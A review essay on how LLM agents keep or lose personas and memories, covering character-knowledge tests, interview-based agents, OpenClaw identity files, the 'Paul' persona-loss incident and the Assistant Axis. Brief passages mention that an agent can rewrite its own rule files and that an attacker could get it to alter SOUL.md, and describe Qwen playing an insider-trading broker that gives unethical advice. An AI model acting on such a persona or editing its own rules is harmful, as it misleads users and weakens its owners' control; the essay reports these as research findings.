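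To test knowledge, Tang and colleagues wrote 4,386 questions about eight novels with the help of a language model and checked them against the books. In 2,442 of them, the character could know the answer and should pick it from four options. In the other 1,944, the character could not, and should choose a fifth option, refusing to answer. A program matched the replies of the agents, all on GPT-5 mini, to the correct option. The combined score is a weighted harmonic mean:

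score = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁/a₁ + n₂/a₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of recall and refusal questions, and a₁ and a₂ are the shares of each that the agent gets right. The formula lowers the score of an agent that does well on one kind of question by doing worse on the other.

| Version | Recall correct (%) | Refusal correct (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 68.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 |
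| Character profile only | 36.4 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| No scene summaries | 79.6 | 47.0 | 60.9 |
| No stored facts | 10.8 | 93.1 | 17.8 |
| Facts without limits on who may know them | 55.0 | 49.8 | 52.6 |
| Facts with randomly assigned limits | 30.5 | 77.2 | 41.6 |

The agent needs the stored facts. Without them, it refuses almost everything, so it scores 93.1 per cent on refusals but is nearly useless for recall. The harmonic mean of its scores is 17.8 per cent, while an ordinary average would be 47 per cent. A profile cannot replace the stored facts, because an agent with just a profile answers only about a third of the recall questions correctly.

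Limiting what each character can retrieve also matters. When Tang and colleagues kept the same facts but let every character retrieve all of them, accuracy in refusing questions outside a character's knowledge fell from 81.2 to 49.8 per cent. Recall of the character's own past also fell, perhaps because the extra facts crowded out the useful ones.

The evidence about personality is much weaker. GPT-4o scored the agents' stories from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. Without the personality layer, the score for consistency with the character's core traits fell from 4.93 to 3.30, while the score for accurate knowledge fell only from 4.88 to 4.80. Tang and colleagues take this as support for the layer. But the core-traits score fell slightly further when either of the other layers was removed, to 3.15 without the scene summaries and to 3.23 without the facts.

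GPT-4o may have preferred the stories from the full system. It scored each full version alongside a reduced one, and for immersion the full version averaged 5.00 while the reduced versions averaged 3.00 to 3.03. Such uniform gaps suggest that GPT-4o was judging which story was better rather than making seven separate judgements. The knowledge score is also doubtful, because removing all the facts lowered it only to 4.68, although the same removal cut recall from 68.1 to 10.8 per cent in the multiple-choice test. Either the story scripts supplied the missing facts, or GPT-4o rarely noticed that they were missing.

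Direct comparisons gave a different result. GPT-4o rated the full version truer to the character than the version without the personality layer in 35 of 60 scripted stories and 30 of 60 unscripted ones. These results are compatible with no difference between the versions. Tang and colleagues note that the agents still had preset lines and behaviours from BookWorld, the earlier system that supplied the scripts. Removing the personality layer while leaving other persona text in the prompt has the same weakness as removing Scrooge's memories while keeping his profile.

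The value of the whole memory system also varied with the underlying model. In unscripted stories, Tang and colleagues compared ReverieMem with an agent that had only a character profile. GPT-4o judged ReverieMem truer to the character in 97.3 per cent of comparisons when the underlying model was GPT-5 mini, but in only 30.4 per cent when it was DeepSeek V4 Pro. One possible explanation is that a strong model can play a well-known character from a short description, and that long instructions and retrieved facts make its portrayal worse. Tang and colleagues themselves mention differences in scale, architecture and post-training without deciding between them.

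### How often a character needs its past

If a profile is enough for most of what a character says, deleting the character's memories will do little damage on average but a great deal at a few moments. Li and colleagues offer some evidence on how often dialogue depends on memories. They extracted 181,137 turns of dialogue from 75 novels and gave each character a pool of earlier scenes in which that character was present, summarised from the character's point of view. For each turn, a language model saw the character's actual reply and wrote an explanation of which memories, if any, lay behind it, and a second model checked the explanation. In 62.8 per cent of turns, the explanation used no memory from the pool.

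That share is a model's judgment about fictional people, and a reply may depend on the past in ways that no explanation mentions. But it is consistent with the results Li and colleagues got when they limited the number of memories their own trained agent could see. GPT-5.5 scored the agent's dialogue from 0 to 100, and the average score was 3.18 points higher with five memories than with none. It rose another 0.61 points with ten memories, then fell by 0.81 with twenty. The agent had a profile throughout, so the gains came from adding memories to a description.

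A memory in the prompt may also go unused. Li and colleagues trained their agent to think before it speaks, and one step is to pick out relevant memories and work out how they bear on the decision. When they removed that step, dialogue quality fell by 3.1 points, about as much as the agent had gained from its first five memories. Some ablations that find little value in memory may therefore have tested models that don't use it much.

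A scene from *Stones from the River* is one example where many memories matter. Trudi, who keeps a lending library, is sheltering a boy, Konrad, and his mother from the Nazis, and he has to leave that night. To comfort him without naming the danger, she tells him about a magic island. The explanation for one of her turns draws on nine earlier scenes, including the one in which the story began. Her profile already mentions her months of caring for Konrad and her attachment to him. If an experimenter deleted her memories, she would probably still be tender and protective, but she would have to invent a new story, and Konrad would notice the change.

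### Characters the model already knows

A model trained on *A Christmas Carol* can play Scrooge without a character description or memories. Experiments on famous characters may therefore underestimate how much descriptions and memories contribute, because the model has already learned the same material in training.

Gao and colleagues try to control for this by hiding titles and names in both training and testing, so Scrooge becomes "Character 1". When they put the names and titles back, every model became more accurate. Their three trained models gained between 0.51 and 1.82 points, less than the models they had not trained. They conclude that the trained models rely on the supplied text rather than on memories of the books.

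The comparison supports the narrower claim that names add little to what the trained models already get from the anonymous text. It cannot detect prior knowledge that a model recalls because it recognises the plot. Replacing names with numbers does not disguise a miser who hates Christmas and later vows to live by the lessons of the past, present and future, and the procedure deliberately keeps place names. A model that recognised Scrooge from these details could use what it knows about him in both conditions. The trained models were also trained on about 270,000 anonymous examples, which may have made them less likely to use names when given them.

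Gao and colleagues also excluded 28 works from their own training, and the trained models did almost as well on these as on new episodes from the other 115, with differences of at most 0.6 points. This is good evidence that the skill transfers to other books. However, the underlying models' original training data probably included many of the same novels, so the result does not show that the characters were new to the models.

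Tang and colleagues penalise a model for using prior knowledge by including refusal questions, which the character has no way of answering. With only a profile, GPT-5 mini answered 62 per cent of them, though some of those answers were probably guesses. In the version without scene summaries, the agent could still retrieve only facts that the character was allowed to know, yet it answered more than half of the refusal questions. It must have guessed or drawn on what it knew of the novels.

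Unpublished characters would remove the problem, and so would private individuals whom the model has never read about.

### Agents based on interviews with real people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), several of whom also created Smallville, ran such an experiment in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, using agents based on interviews with real Americans. An AI interviewer asked each participant about their life story and their views on society, producing transcripts that averaged 6,491 words. The scaffold puts a person's entire transcript into the prompt, without retrieval, and instructs the model to imitate that person.

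The participants and their agents then answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes and behaviour. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 81.25 per cent of the time. The agents matched their participants' first answers 68.85 per cent of the time. Park and colleagues divide the agents' figure by the participants' and report a normalised accuracy of 0.85. An agent that guessed at random would score about 0.33 on this measure.

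For comparison, other agents received a short paragraph that the participants had written about themselves, much like John Lin's opening description. These agents scored 0.70, no better than the 0.71 scored by agents given only the person's age, gender, race and political ideology. The paragraph helped much more with personality. On the Big Five traits, scored as a correlation adjusted for the participants' own consistency, agents given the paragraph reached 0.75, compared with 0.80 for agents given the interview and 0.55 for agents given only demographic facts. A short self-description can apparently convey traits such as shyness and conscientiousness, but not opinions on subjects such as taxes or religion.

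Besides recording a person's experiences, the interview had the advantages of being far longer than the paragraph and including the person's self-descriptions and opinions. Park and colleagues partly addressed the difference in length by deleting a random 80 per cent of each transcript. Agents given the remaining 1,300 words or so still scored 0.79 on the survey. A random fifth of a conversation will usually contain something about family, work and politics, so this result is better evidence that people's accounts of themselves are repetitive than of which parts matter. In another test, a language model reduced the interviews to bullet points that kept the facts but dropped the person's way of speaking, and accuracy was 0.83. The participants' own words therefore contributed little to predicting their answers, but a multiple-choice survey does not test whether an agent talks like the person.

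These results date from 2024. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the tests on the same participants with Claude Opus 5.5. Agents with the full interview matched 69.4 per cent of survey answers, almost the same as before, so a model two years newer got hardly more out of the transcripts. With 80 per cent of the interview missing they matched 67.1 per cent, and with the bullet points 68.7 per cent. The revision also tested agents that had both the interview and the participant's answers to other survey questions:

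| Text in the prompt | Correlation with the person's Big Five traits | Average error in economic games |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Short self-description | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 0.95 | 0.21 |

The revision also helps explain why a short description does so poorly on opinions. Park and colleagues compared each agent's answers with those of the real person and with those of an agent that had only demographic facts. Agents with the self-description agreed with the demographic agent 15.6 percentage points more often than with the person. The model seems to fill gaps in a description with what is typical of people of that kind. Agents with both the interview and the survey answers agreed slightly more often with the person than with the demographic agent, by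 3.6 points.

Park and colleagues estimate that the transcripts of two-hour interviews state the answer to about one survey question in ten and give a basis for inferring the answer to about four more. For the remaining half, the model has little to go on except its general knowledge of people. Even when an agent is built on a long record, many of its opinions may therefore come from the model's training, and they could change when a developer replaces the model.

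The economic games measured choices with real money at stake, such as how much to share with a stranger. None of the texts helped the agents predict these choices. Every kind of agent was about as inaccurate as predicting the average amount for everyone, which gives an error of 0.28. The additional text made the agents slightly worse at telling generous participants from selfish ones, although this difference was not significant for the interview alone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how they act when money or reputation is involved. A record of what participants had done with money might have predicted the games better, but the interviewer did not collect one.

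## Identity files and the system prompt in always-on agents

The experimenters who built agents from novels and interviews included each description in every call to the model. An agent that runs for weeks on its owner's computer depends on software to do this, even when nobody is talking to it. Many such agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that spread widely in early 2026. It connects a language model of the owner's choice to messaging apps, files and a scheduler, and it stores the persona in a few text files. In February 2026, a fault in one of these agents stopped the persona text from reaching the model while the conversation continued. The experiments that followed show that a model can have plenty of information about a persona in its context and still not speak as that persona.

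### What the files hold and when the model sees them

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw's files as they were in February. On first launch, a script called BOOTSTRAP.md guides the owner through naming the agent, giving it a personality and recording facts about the owner. The answers go into other files, and the agent then deletes the script.

| File | Contents | When the model sees it |
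|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Character, tone and limits on behaviour | Every turn |
| IDENTITY.md | Name, self-description and emoji | Every turn |
| AGENTS.md | Rules, priorities and instructions for using memory | Every turn |
| USER.md | The owner's name, time zone and preferences | Every turn |
| TOOLS.md | Notes on local tools | Every turn |
| HEARTBEAT.md | Checklist for scheduled checks | Every turn, not just during checks |
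| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts, preferences and decisions | Every turn in private sessions, never in group chats |
| Daily logs | Running notes on events | When the agent opens or searches them |

If John Lin ran on OpenClaw, his love of helping people would be in SOUL.md, his name in IDENTITY.md, and Eddy's composition in that day's log. In Smallville, these were all entries in one list and competed for space in the prompt. OpenClaw would include John's character in every prompt, whatever the conversation was about, and would search only for his older experiences.

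*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) gives much the same account, based on reading OpenClaw's code and comparing copies of the disk before and after each action. The software puts MEMORY.md into the prompt, but the agent reads the two latest daily logs only because of an instruction in AGENTS.md. An agent that skipped this step could therefore keep its character while forgetting what happened the day before.

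Shapira and colleagues ran six agents for two weeks. A participant complained in a group channel that one of them, Ash, kept telling him his emails had arrived empty. Eight hours later he asked Ash in a private channel whether it remembered the conversation. Ash replied that it woke up fresh each session and kept only what was in its memory files. When he pasted in the transcript, Ash accepted it as its own past and apologised again, even though it had no memory of the conversation.

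The owner can open any of these files in a text editor, and OpenClaw's documentation calls them "user-editable". The agent can also rewrite them, including its own rules. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, points out that an attacker could get an agent with this access to change its SOUL.md.

OpenClaw also runs the agent when nobody has written to it. By default, the scheduler starts a turn, called a heartbeat, every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day. In each heartbeat, the agent works through HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needs attention, it returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the software hides from the owner. An agent whose owner writes twice a day therefore spends nearly all its turns on heartbeats.

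OpenClaw's *system prompt* page says that the software adds the identity files to the prompt on every turn, but another page in the documentation says that it adds them on the first turn of a new session. The pages may describe different versions, or different ways of running the model. The timing determined whether the agent in the February incident spoke as its persona.

### Designs that keep character apart from memory

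In *SemaClaw*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a framework inspired by OpenClaw that separates character from memory more strictly. They argue that if a scaffold mixes accumulated knowledge with identity, the agent's behaviour will shift unpredictably as its memory grows. SemaClaw therefore assembles three texts under separate headings for each call to the model. SOUL.md describes who the agent is, MEMORY.md holds what it remembers, and the workspace files set out what the current project requires. The owner can switch projects without clearing the conversation, so a code-reviewing agent could keep the same character when it moves to another program.

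When a conversation fills three-quarters of the context window, SemaClaw replaces it with a summary. This would also remove the persona text added at the start of the session, so SemaClaw appends it again in a new message.

The separation keeps new memories from altering the character by accident, but the character can still change. SemaClaw writes the first version of SOUL.md, and both the user and the agent can edit it afterwards. Zhu and colleagues imagine a code reviewer whose file has gradually come to describe a general assistant. Other agents would keep sending it code because the scaffold finds it by name, and SemaClaw cannot detect the change. Zhu and colleagues call their design choices working bets. The experiment they cite for the importance of scaffolds raised a coding agent's task completion from 52.8 to 66.5 per cent without changing the model, but it did not test whether a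 persona lasts.

Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, proposes spreading an agent's identity across six files, so that it could lose one and remain recognisable. He takes the idea from Oliver Sacks's patient Jimmie G., who could no longer form memories but still responded to music and took part in religious services. Two of the files are SOUL.md and MEMORY.md. The other four would cover learned procedures, what matters most to the agent, its relationships, and core values against which to check its behaviour. His program, soul.py, has only SOUL.md and MEMORY.md, and he says the full design has not been demonstrated.

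Menon also gives a formula for how much identity survives the loss of a file:

remaining identity ≥ 1 − wⱼ − Σδᵢ

Here wⱼ is the lost file's share of the agent's identity, and each δᵢ is the resulting reduction in a remaining file's contribution. Suppose SOUL.md contributes 0.6 and MEMORY.md 0.4. If losing SOUL.md reduces the memories' contribution by 0.1, at least 0.3 of the identity remains. If the memories contribute nothing without SOUL.md, the reduction is 0.4 and the guaranteed remainder is zero. With these weights, the result depends only on how useful the memories are without SOUL.md, and Menon acknowledges that measuring this would require ablations.

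Menon's definition of identity would also need narrowing before anyone could test it. He treats an agent as the same at two times if the probabilities of its replies have changed by less than some threshold, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. But an agent that learns its owner's new address will answer some questions quite differently, and on this measure that could count against its identity as much as becoming rude. A test of character would have to leave out questions whose answers ought to change.

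Menon expects that an agent's memories could help reconstruct its character if it loses SOUL.md. The February incident nearly tested this, because the agent lost the description of its character but still had its conversation history.

### How Paul stopped speaking as Paul

Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an agent called Paul, which ran on a customised version of OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of heartbeats, its user greeted it on Discord. The agent spoke of Paul as someone else and said it could not message the user on Discord, although its reply had just arrived there. The user answered, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate," and on the next turn the agent seemed to be Paul again.

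Fraile Navarro first suspected that a long run of repetitive heartbeats, which contained little specific to Paul, had displaced the persona, much as Shanahan and colleagues expect a growing conversation to overwrite a short description. To test this, he rebuilt the incident from a backup, using the original heartbeat prompt, tool outputs and message format, and had Opus 4.5 generate the heartbeat replies. He also replayed the recovered conversation word for word. The agent answered as Paul in all 46 attempts.

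The replays failed to reproduce the incident because their system prompt always contained the persona, while the real agent's did not. OpenClaw was running the model through a second scaffold with its own system prompt. When OpenClaw started a session, it passed the persona to this scaffold as an addition to the system prompt. The scaffold did not keep the addition between calls, and OpenClaw did not pass it again when resuming the session. Every turn after the first therefore ran without Paul's description, the heartbeat instructions and the channel information.

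Fraile Navarro confirmed this by recording what the software sent to the model. In a two-turn session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second. The missing 17,176 characters were the added sections, while the 21 conversation messages were intact.

The 46 successful replays show that heartbeats do not reliably displace a persona that is still in the system prompt, but they don't rule out occasional failures. If the true failure rate were 5 per cent, all 46 attempts would still succeed nearly one time in ten. At that rate, an agent that answered ten greetings a day would fail about every other day.

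### With and without the persona text

The main experiment used Claude Code as the second scaffold. The scaffold sent the persona on every turn in one condition and, as in the incident, only on the first turn in the other. Each session had 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before the user's original greeting.

Fraile Navarro checked the agent's reply to the greeting for three failures: including the heartbeat acknowledgement, failing to recognise the channel, and treating Paul as somebody else. A language model from a different family judged the last two without knowing the condition. It agreed closely with a human coder, with a kappa of 0.93 for the channel and 0.80 for identity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

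| Persona text | Heartbeats | Included the acknowledgement | Failed to recognise the channel | Treated Paul as somebody else | Any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 1 to 15 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| First turn only | 1 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| First turn only | 3 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| First turn only | 7 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
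| First turn only | 15 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Without the persona text, 37 of 40 sessions failed, compared with none of the 20 that had it (p = 4.2 × 10⁻¹³). All ten sessions with one heartbeat failed in some way, so more heartbeats could not have raised the failure rate. The number of agents that treated Paul as somebody else could have risen, but it fell slightly before rising at fifteen heartbeats.

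More heartbeats did change how the agents failed. After one heartbeat, half the agents answered the greeting with only the acknowledgement. After fifteen, none did, and the agents were more likely to explain that the message was meant for Paul. Fifteen heartbeats take about seven and a half hours on the default schedule, but Fraile Navarro ran them in quick succession, so we can't tell from the experiment what happens over days or weeks.

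Some of these failures may not concern the persona, since an agent with no information about its channel has little reason to think it is on Discord and might have been describing what it could see. A follow-up partly addresses this. When the scaffold restored the missing text for the greeting, all ten agents answered as Paul. Another ten did so when the restored text left out the line naming Discord as the channel. In five more sessions, the persona text was present at the start, missing on the next turn and then restored. In all five, the agent treated Paul as a third person while the text was missing and spoke as Paul once it returned. The heartbeats had therefore not done lasting damage to the conversation.

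Fraile Navarro attributes much of this stability to the privileged position of the system prompt. But he compared persona text in the system prompt with no persona text beyond what remained in the conversation. He didn't test the same text in an ordinary message. That test would matter to users of SemaClaw, which restores the persona in a message labelled as coming from the user.

The agents that stopped being Paul usually identified themselves as Claude. Fraile Navarro connects this with the default persona the model acquired in training, but Claude Code's own instructions, about 27,000 characters long, were still in the prompt and may also have led the agents to identify as Claude. Running the agent with an empty system prompt, or in a scaffold that gives its assistant another name, would help separate the effects of training from those of the prompt. The study tested only one model in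 one software setup, so it can't show whether other models would abandon a persona as readily.

### Conversing normally as Claude

Fraile Navarro calls a persona "represented" when information about it is available in the context, and "enacted" when the agent uses "I" to mean that persona. On the resumed turns Paul was still represented, because the conversation contained a lot of information about him, but the agent had mostly stopped enacting him.

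The loss was easy to see in the incident because the user had addressed the agent by name. Fraile Navarro repeated the test without the persona text, this time leaving "Paul" out of the greeting. None of the ten agents treated Paul as somebody else, and their replies seemed normal. When he asked them directly who they were, all ten said they were Claude, so the name had not caused the change of identity.

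The apparent recovery in the incident was equally unreliable. After agents in the main experiment failed, the user's message about reading them on Discord restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 sessions. More often, the agent thought this message, too, belonged to someone else's conversation. One wrote, "Still a conversation between [the user] and Paul — not for me."

Fraile Navarro asked the agents, "who am I talking to right now?" Of 18 recovered agents, 13 said they were Claude, four said they were Claude and described Paul as a role or a label, and one spoke as Paul. All 17 agents that still had the persona text spoke as Paul, typically adding that they ran on Opus 4.5. Recovered agents could evidently hold a conversation with Paul's user without speaking as Paul.

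These counts come from a coding scheme that Fraile Navarro changed after the experiment. The original categories left it unclear whether a reply such as "Paul Opus 4.5 under the hood" meant Paul or both Paul and the model. Under those categories, the number of control agents counted as Paul ranged from 6 to all 17, depending on which of three language models did the coding. A second scheme counted only replies that named Paul without naming the model, and it gave zero for both groups. The final scheme classifies each reply by which of the two identities takes the first-person role, and all three coders agreed on every reply.

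The difference is unlikely to come from trying several coding schemes and choosing one that produced it, because the planned scheme with the planned judge had already given 0 of 18 against 15 of 17. Under the final scheme, 13 recovered agents and none of the controls also counted as identifying simply as Claude. Fraile Navarro reports the revised scheme as a secondary analysis, which seems fair.

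The experiment separates identity from the ability to converse, but not from manner or traits. The scoring covered the three signs of failure and the agents' answers about their identity, but not whether they kept Paul's humour, opinions or way of working. An agent that called itself Claude in a "normal" conversation might have been continuing Paul's character under another name, or it might have been an ordinary assistant being polite.

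The result is discouraging for Menon's proposal. The agents had Paul's conversation but often read it as somebody else's. In terms of Menon's formula, the memories lost much of their value without the description. But a conversation full of heartbeats differs from a memory file written to preserve a character, and the remaining system prompt may have supplied a competing identity.

### When a conversation keeps the persona going

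Removing the persona text did not always cause visible failure. In another follow-up, Fraile Navarro replaced the heartbeats with an exchange between the agent and a human that contained many details of the persona, then resumed the session without the persona text. None of the 20 agents treated Paul as somebody else.

One explanation is that the latest exchange strongly influences the next reply. An agent that has just been talking as Paul will most naturally continue as Paul. After a heartbeat that ended in an acknowledgement, it may most naturally give another acknowledgement, which is how half the agents answered the greeting after a single heartbeat. Fraile Navarro notes that a persona-rich first exchange did not preserve the persona in agents that then went through heartbeats. If recency is the reason, an agent that had lost its persona description would stay in character while its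 user kept talking to it, but could lose the persona during the first idle half-hour.

But Fraile Navarro acknowledges that he changed two things at once. The exchange came from a human instead of a timer, and it was also full of information about Paul. He could separate their effects by testing a heartbeat containing a question about Paul's own plans and a human message only about the weather.

He also reports no answers from these 20 agents to the identity question. This is a serious gap because the ten agents in the other follow-up had seemed just as healthy until he asked them who they were, and all ten said they were Claude. The 20 may have been speaking as Paul, or they may have reverted to Claude without showing it.

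There is some reason to think the conversation made a real difference. The original greeting addressed the agent as Paul, and after a single heartbeat 8 of 10 agents responded as if Paul were someone else. If the 20 agents received the same greeting, they at least accepted the name. Accepting a name is weaker than claiming it, though, as the recovered agents that called Paul a label show. Asking the 20 agents who they were would have shown whether conversation can preserve Paul's identity or only hide its loss.

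### Why an owner might not notice

OpenClaw's delivery system made the fault harder to detect. It removed heartbeat acknowledgements from the beginning and end of a reply, and sent nothing if no other text was left. By Fraile Navarro's count, this would have silently discarded 9 of the 37 failed replies. The other 28 would have reached the user, 19 of them without the acknowledgement that revealed the fault. An owner might have received no answer to a message sent after a short idle period, or a puzzling reply about Paul after a longer one.

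Three months after the incident, someone else independently reported the same fault, in which resumed sessions "operate as generic Claude instead of the defined identity". OpenClaw's developers then made the software re-send the persona on every turn by default, but kept the old behaviour as an option.

An owner could not have found the cause by reading the conversation. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw does not save the complete text it sends to the model, and that its record of which identity files it included may be missing or show only the latest state. Paul's transcript contained the entire conversation, but Fraile Navarro had to read the program's source code to find that the description of Paul was no longer in the prompt.

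## Long sessions, compaction and the model's default persona

Paul stopped speaking as Paul because his scaffold had dropped his description from the prompt. A persona can also weaken as the conversation grows, even while its description is still in the prompt.

One possible reason is the way a model uses its context. To produce each token, the model combines information from the earlier tokens, giving each a weight. This is called attention, and in each attention calculation the weights add up to 1. If John Lin's description took up 300 tokens and the model spread its attention evenly, the description would get 20 per cent of it in a context of 1,500 tokens, but only 1 per cent in a context of 30,000. Real models spread their attention very unevenly and are trained to favour the system prompt, but the description still has to share that attention with every new message.

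Kenneth Li, Tianle Liu and colleagues (2024) found in an early paper, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, that chatbots drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) summarise the proposed cause as "attention decay", a decline in the model's attention to the system prompt.

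The content of a conversation may matter as much as its length. According to the role-play account, a dozen curt answers from John make another one likely, even if he was described as kind.

Junhyuk Choi and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of agents talking to each other in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*. According to *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the agents' identities drifted over 72 utterances on 36 themes, and larger models drifted more. The larger models were not given longer conversations, so competition for attention does not by itself predict this difference. Drift may also level off. Ding and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dongre and colleagues in which it stabilized over dialogues of eight to ten turns.

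These early studies looked at what models wrote and did not establish what a model moves towards when it drifts. The persona selection model suggests that it moves towards the default persona, the Assistant.

### Locating the default persona inside a model

Lu and colleagues used a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text, to measure how close it is to its default persona. They used system prompts to assign 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, to each of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In each role, the model answered the same 240 questions under five differently worded prompts, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another model filtered out answers that did not take on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for the role.

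In all three models, these vectors differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters, such as bards, ghosts and leviathans, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default persona lay almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as a difference between averages:

axis = average activations of the default persona − average activations of the fully played roles

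Projecting the activations of any answer onto this axis gives a single number for how Assistant-like the model is at that moment.

To check that the axis affects behaviour, the experimenters added a multiple of it to the activations while the models were answering. When Qwen was told that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When they kept the same system prompt but pushed the activations away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. The persona text alone therefore does not determine whether the agent speaks as an assistant doing a job or as an apparent person who has that job.

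The axis seems to come partly from pre-training. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the Assistant end, the models became more likely to describe themselves as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants. This supports the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training refines a character the model has already learned.

### What moved the models and what held them

Lu and colleagues next had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models under study had no system prompt, so they began as the Assistant. They stayed close to this persona while helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical ones about AI.

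The models moved furthest from their default persona after messages that pressed them to reflect on their own workings, demanded to know what their experience was like, disclosed emotional distress or asked for writing in a particular voice. They stayed close to it after requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions.

The user's latest message had by far the clearest effect. A statistical model given only the meaning of that message could explain 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the answer had moved from the previous one. We would not expect this if a persona wore away steadily as a conversation grew longer. In a conversation about grief, the user keeps sending messages about grief, and each may move the model to roughly the same position on the axis. Earlier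 turns still matter indirectly, because they shape what the user writes next.

For an agent with an assigned persona, the pull towards the Assistant can itself cause drift. In one conversation, the first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen began far from the Assistant and gave unethical advice. Questions about its background moved it further away, while requests for ordinary explanations brought it back. Eventually it reached the Assistant's usual range, and on half of the reruns it refused to help with a fake passport, even though the instruction to play the broker was still in the context.

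That is a single conversation, and training specifically discourages the broker's conduct, but it clearly shows a persona losing its influence while the text remains. John Lin, who might spend all day answering practical questions about medicines, would be in a similar position, though his similarity to the Assistant would hide the change.

Lu and colleagues also found a way to hold a model near its default. They call it activation capping:

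h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the vector of activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose v has length 1, τ is 5 and the projection is 3. The minimum is then −2, so the formula adds 2v to the activations and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is above 5, the formula leaves the activations unchanged.

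Capping several layers at once cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent when prompts assigned a malicious persona, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Qwen still played the broker, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives. Capping could therefore suit a developer who wants a character with the Assistant's ethical limits, but it would be little use for maintaining a rude character.

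The axis measures distance from the Assistant and doesn't identify the character that has replaced it. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, though the demon gives more harmful answers. None of the three models was a frontier model or had been trained to reason at length, and all the users in these 15-turn conversations were simulated.

### Fifty-seven real sessions

Fifteen turns is short for an agent that works all day. Ding and colleagues collected 57 sessions from 29 people who had used either Claude Code or Codex CLI, both coding agents, in their own work. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns. Most were software projects, though eight were research or writing. The study examined the default persona, a helpful programming assistant.

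Questioning an agent about itself mid-session would alter the rest of the session. Ding and colleagues therefore copied the conversation at intervals, asked the copy a question and then discarded it. Before asking, they told the model to set the coding task aside. Their five main questions included which programming language was its favourite, whether it ever tired of helping with bugs and which part of itself it would redesign.

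Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 to 3 without being told which condition they came from. An answer scores 3 if it carefully disclaims personal preferences, and 0 if it names Python as a favourite and defends the choice without a disclaimer. Drift in this study therefore means specifically that a model that usually denies having tastes begins to express them.

A long context might affect the answers whatever it contained. As a control, Ding and colleagues gave the model meaningless filler text with the same number of characters and the same arrangement of turns. The drift gap for a model at one point in a session is

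Δ = (1/|P|) × Σₚ (Jₚ with filler − Jₚ with the session)

where P is the set of questions and Jₚ is the average score for question p. A positive gap means that the real session made the answers less like the standard assistant's. For Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over 12 points in one session, the scores were 2.23 with filler and 1.40 with the session, a gap of 0.83.

They compared 23 models on that one session, in which Claude Code had taken 9,643 steps. For 17 of the models, the gap was at least 0.30. Neither the company that made a model nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the size of the gap, as a few examples show:

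| Model | Score with filler | Score with the session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

The gap measures how much a model changed, so it doesn't rank models by how well they keep to the default persona. Claude Opus 4.1 looks stable by this measure, but it expressed preferences freely even after filler. GPT-4o is one of the 17 models that shifted, but its answers after the session were still far closer to the standard assistant's than Opus 4.1's were in either condition.

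The comparison also gave every model a transcript that Claude had written. A shift in GPT-4o or Llama might therefore mean that the model was adopting Claude's way of speaking. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this, and have not tested all 23 models on sessions that each model had produced itself.

### An early shift that compaction does not undo

The shift can appear within a few dozen steps. Of four Anthropic models examined more closely, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap after five steps but reached 0.68 by step 25. Opus 4.1 never showed a clear shift. When Ding and colleagues ran all 57 sessions on the newer Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through, and was slightly smaller in the last third than in the first.

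Slow erosion is therefore unlikely to explain these sessions. Something in the first stretch of real work seems to set how the model answers, and later work changes it little.

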